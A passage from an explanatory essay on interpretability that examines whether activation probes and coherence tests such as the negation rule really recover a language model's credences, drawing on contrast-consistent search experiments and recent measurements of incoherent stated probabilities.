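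A probe's output can also depend entirely on a model's beliefs without matching them. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about stocks, so the investor forecasts the opposite of whatever the uncle predicts. The forecasts depend on the uncle's beliefs, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them to invest. Reversed credences still satisfy the negation rule, since credences of 0.2 in a claim and 0.8 in its negation become 0.8 and 0.2. But they can break the rule that a conjunction is no more probable than either of its parts. If the uncle gives 0.3 to one share rising, 0.2 to another rising and 0.1 to both rising, the reversed credences are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

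### Why any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the negation rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove how little the negation rule excludes. They study contrast-consistent search, the method that trains a probe without truth labels. Take any way of sorting questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Now suppose that for each question q, a probe returns

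$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q)$$

The two credences always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. The probe has the best possible score, and its answer to every question is just h.

A logistic probe never returns exactly 0 or 1, but a second theorem covers intermediate values. Given any probe and any classification of the questions, one can construct a new probe by replacing both credences with 1 minus their value wherever the original probe's answer differs from the classification. For example, credences of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, so the negation gap is still 0.1. The other term of the loss also stays the same if it treats 0 and 1 alike. The original term rewards only credences near 0, so Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrical version. The new probe therefore has the same loss as the old one but returns the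 chosen classification.

The proofs assume that the probe can be any function of the question. They don't show that a linear probe could compute such a function, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the result depends on which features the training favours, and they see no argument that these must include the model's knowledge.

Testing more rules, such as those for "and" and "or", can exclude arbitrary values for compound statements, but it can't exclude a consistent, false picture of the world. For example, if we assign truth values to ten logically independent statements by tossing a coin and work out all their compounds from truth tables, the result satisfies every rule of probability because it describes a possible world. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments matches the facts.

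### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested which features training favours in practice by adding distractions to the prompts of three models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B. The task was to tell whether a film review was positive. They ended both texts in the pair with "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and with "Shed" for the other half.

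Without the words "Banana" and "Shed", the probes for Chinchilla mostly recovered the sentiment of the review. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A probe that only detected "Banana" would have given both texts in a pair the same credence, which violates the negation rule. These probes must therefore have detected a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", which is the kind of solution the theorem describes.

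In a more realistic version, the prompt included a random opinion from a character, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. This happened after one mention of her opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several in T5-FLAN-XXL. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the answer, rather than represent her opinion.

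Another experiment makes that explanation less likely. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who deliberately gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. The prompt didn't include her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of Chinchilla's contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give for texts about companies, but did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes stayed accurate.

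Probes trained with truth labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answer despite the distractions. Two methods that ignore consistency, principal component analysis and clustering, also found the distinction between bananas and sheds. Both methods pick out the strongest patterns of variation in the activations, which suggests that contrast-consistent search often does little more than find such patterns.

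All three models are now old, and instruction tuning seemed to make the probes harder to distract. But the concern is more general, because a model that predicts text by many people benefits from representing what each of them believes. A representation of a consistent person's beliefs would be coherent, so stricter coherence tests could still fail to distinguish it from the model's own belief.

### Coherence learned from the labels

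Training a probe on truth labels helps it ignore irrelevant features such as the word "banana", but its credences may then be coherent only because the labels are. This may have happened with Dies and colleagues' probes. If a probe's credences differ from the labels by at most ε on average, its average negation gap is at most 2ε. An average error of 0.05 therefore guarantees an average gap of at most 0.1, whatever the model believes.

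The probe's mistakes are more informative. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to a false statement. The negation is true, so the labels train the probe to give it a high credence too. If the mistake were isolated, the negation would also get about 0.9. If the negation gets 0.1 instead, the two credences are coherent even though both contradict the labels. Researchers could report the negation gap separately for statements the probe gets wrong. A small gap there would suggest that the probe reads some coherent quantity in the model, such as a mistaken belief or a popular misconception.

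Three controls would also help:

| Control | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out logical forms: train on simple sentences and test on "and", "or" and "neither ... nor" | Whether coherence extends to forms that had no labels in training | The probe may read a coherent rival to belief |
| Coin-toss labels: give each basic statement a random truth value and label its compounds to match | How much coherence the training produces by itself | Any extra coherence in the truth probe could have several causes |
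| A separate text encoder: train the same kind of probe on vectors from a simpler model | Whether the wording is enough to produce the coherence | The model may also believe what the wording suggests |

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their probes on sentences containing "not", a form held out of training, and the probes failed. Such a test is demanding but fair, because researchers want to use probes on sentences unlike those in the training data.

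A control probe trained on coin-toss labels has to be tested on new compounds of the statements in its training data, because no probe can predict a coin toss for a new statement. If the control probe is as coherent on these compounds as a probe trained on the true labels, the coherence probably comes from the probe's training.

Villuri and colleagues found that a classifier given only a conclusion could often predict whether it was valid. The text encoder addresses this problem. If an encoder's credences are as coherent as the probe's, coherence gives no reason to think that the probe found anything specific to the model. The model could still have the belief, though, since the encoder may represent some of the same facts.

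### When a faithful probe should fail

If a model has credences of 0.9 in A and 0.3 in not-A, a perfect probe has a negation gap of 0.2. A probe that returned 0.8 and 0.2 would pass the coherence test but misreport both credences. Choosing the most coherent of several probes or layers could therefore mean choosing a less faithful one. Incoherence counts less against a probe when we expect the model itself to be incoherent, and recent measurements show that models' answers are often far from coherent.

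In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) asked small open models to play a participant in a discussion. Each prompt contained a claim, the participant's current probability for it and other people's probabilities, and the model had to reply with an updated probability. A matching prompt replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p. Both prompts contain the same information, so the answers should sum to 1.

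Qwen3-4B's answers summed to 1.18 on average over 2,304 simulated situations. On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, the average sum was 1.19 and the average gap was 0.33. The average sum was 1.35 for the claims that fact-checkers had supported and 1.02 for those they had refuted. The sum for refuted claims was close to 1 because errors in opposite directions cancelled, and the average gap for those claims was still 0.29.

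Imel and Qi also tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on artificial cases with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. The average gap was two to ten times as large as the change caused by an ordinary paraphrase. The gap persisted when they averaged 80 answers to each prompt, so it wasn't just noise. Even when the prompt included a record of which outcome had occurred, Qwen's answers summed to exactly 1 in only 215 of 288 pairs.

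Matta, Naphade and Zou introduce a broader set of tests, CoherenceBench, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* and develop it in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026). They had Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking answer each factual question 16 times and state, after each answer, how likely it was to be correct. The sum of the probabilities it stated for the different answers to a question differed from 1 by 5.06 on average. If a model gave six different answers and stated a probability of 1 for each, the difference would be 5.

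They also measured confidence as the share of the 16 answers that agreed. They compared two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, with the second step alone, where the prompt names the director. The second step should be easier, but agreement was lower for it on 31.0% of questions. On smaller samples, the rate for five other models ranged from 14% for Llama-3.2-3B to 40% for Llama-3-8B.

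The 31% figure is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Alfred Hitchcock directed a film and knows that he was born in London. Asked where the film's director was born, it will usually answer "London". If the director was actually an obscure woman, a question that names her may leave the model with no idea where she was born. Its confidence falls, but its credences are coherent, because it didn't know that the two questions had the same answer. The same problem affects the test of whether confidence in the whole question equals the product of the confidences in its steps, where the average error was 0.257.

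Sixteen answers also give a noisy estimate. If a model had a 75% chance of giving its usual answer to each question, agreement would still be lower for the second step about 42% of the time by chance. Matta and colleagues found that collecting more answers reduced calibration error but not the differences between paraphrases. This is evidence against noise as the explanation for those differences, but it doesn't show how much of the 31% is noise.

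### Incoherent beliefs or a poor report?

Matta and colleagues acknowledge that when a measure breaks a probability rule, the model's credences may be incoherent, or the measure may misreport them. They propose using paraphrases to tell which. If a measure gives the same result for every wording but still breaks the rules, the credences are probably incoherent. Their own measure fails this check, since agreement changed by 0.163 on average between paraphrases. Stated probabilities changed much less, but mainly because nearly all of them were close to 1. The incoherence could therefore be in the model's beliefs or in how its answers express them.

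A simple bias can make coherent credences look incoherent. Suppose a bias toward agreement adds 0.36 to the log-odds of every credence a model reports. If its credences in A and not-A are both 0.5, its answers are both 0.59 and sum to 1.18. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 would give answers that sum to about 1.07.

A constant bias would always make the sum greater than 1, so it can't explain all of Imel and Qi's results. When they added the original source text to Qwen's prompts in the simulation, the average sum fell from 1.18 to 0.89. The bias might depend on the prompt, or the model might evaluate the two versions differently. The prompts also asked the model to simulate a participant, so the numbers may not reflect its own credences. Imel and Qi warn that interpreting them as internal beliefs would require further evidence.

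A model could also learn to give coherent answers without changing what it believes. Matta and colleagues trained a model by penalising sets of probabilities that a bookmaker could exploit for a guaranteed profit. This made its confidence more coherent than training on the Brier score did, including on data unlike the training data. The training may have changed the model's beliefs or only its reports of them. Probing the model before and after this training would be one way to find out. If the answers became coherent but the probe's negation gaps stayed the same, the training would probably have changed only the reports.

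### Comparing the probe's failures with the model's

A probe and a model's answers can have the same average negation gap without failing on the same statements. The table shows invented values of p(A) + p(not-A) − 1 for four pairs of statements:

| Pair | Model's answers | Probe X | Probe Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

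Both probes have an average gap of 0.15, but probe X's errors correlate with the errors in the answers at 0.99, and probe Y's at −0.14. On a large sample, this difference would be good evidence that probe X and the answers depend on a common incoherent state. The signs of the errors matter because hard statements could produce larger gaps in both measures for unrelated reasons.

Each combination of results has more than one explanation:

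| Result | Possible explanations | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| The probe is coherent and the answers aren't | The model reports coherent beliefs badly, or the probe learned coherence from its labels or reads a coherent rival | Measure the probe's gap on statements it gets wrong |
| Both are incoherent in the same way | The model has incoherent beliefs, or the wording affects both measures | Check whether a text encoder's errors match the answers equally well |
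| Both are incoherent in unrelated ways | At least one measure is poor, or they reflect different internal states | Repeat with rewordings to estimate the noise |

When the probe's credences are coherent but the model's answers aren't, fitting a bias can help show why. If adding one constant to the log-odds of the probe's credences predicts the model's answers on new subjects, the model plausibly has coherent beliefs but reports them with a bias. If no simple adjustment works, the probe may be reading something that the model doesn't use to answer.

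In a false failure, the probe is incoherent because the model is. The best evidence for one is that the probe and the model's answers make the same errors. The researcher should read the activation over the statement, before any question about it, because at the end of a "True or false?" prompt the probe could be reading the answer that the model is about to give. Comparing pairs with the same grammatical form also helps, because otherwise the probe and the answers might agree just because both handle "not" badly.

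Unrelated errors are harder to interpret because noise weakens correlations. If half the variation in the probe's errors and 60% of the variation in the answers' errors persist across rewordings, even a perfect relationship between the persistent parts would give an observed correlation of √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.55. So a correlation of 0.4 might not count against a common source, though one of 0.1 still would.

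### What accuracy and use add

An accuracy test can rule out some of the other quantities a probe might be reading, such as popular opinion, if it includes statements on which those quantities differ from the truth. One such statement is the popular myth that goldfish forget everything within seconds. A probe that gives the myth a high credence may be reading popular opinion, or it may be correctly reading the belief of a model that accepts the myth.

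Levinstein and Herrmann also suggest using statements whose probability is determined by the prompt. A prompt could describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and say that someone draws a ball at random. The credence that the ball is purple should be 0.4, and the probe can't be detecting popular opinion instead, because there is none about this urn. The prompt also determines the right credences for compound statements, such as 0.16 for drawing purple twice if the first ball is put back. A probe could still succeed by detecting the proportions in the text, so the researcher would also need to check whether the model's bets match these credences.

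Requiring that a quantity be used excludes the investor's reversed forecasts, because the uncle doesn't act on them. It should also exclude the "Banana" feature if changing that feature doesn't affect the model's advice. But it doesn't easily exclude Alice's beliefs, because they are useful for writing her next line. A better test would be to shift the representation when no character is involved and check whether the model's advice changes. For the goldfish myth, the researcher could ask the model whether it is worth training a goldfish to come when called.

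Even this can fail to rule out rivals. Truth and popular opinion agree on most facts, so their directions in the activations may be similar. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, shifting the activation along one moves the reading along the other by 80% as much. If the model's advice then changed, the researcher couldn't tell which of the two caused it. The researcher could shift the activation only along the part of each direction that is at right angles to the other, then test statements on which truth and opinion disagree. But this works only for rivals that someone has thought of and measured. A rival that agrees with the model's beliefs on every tested statement could still differ from them on subjects where nobody has labels.
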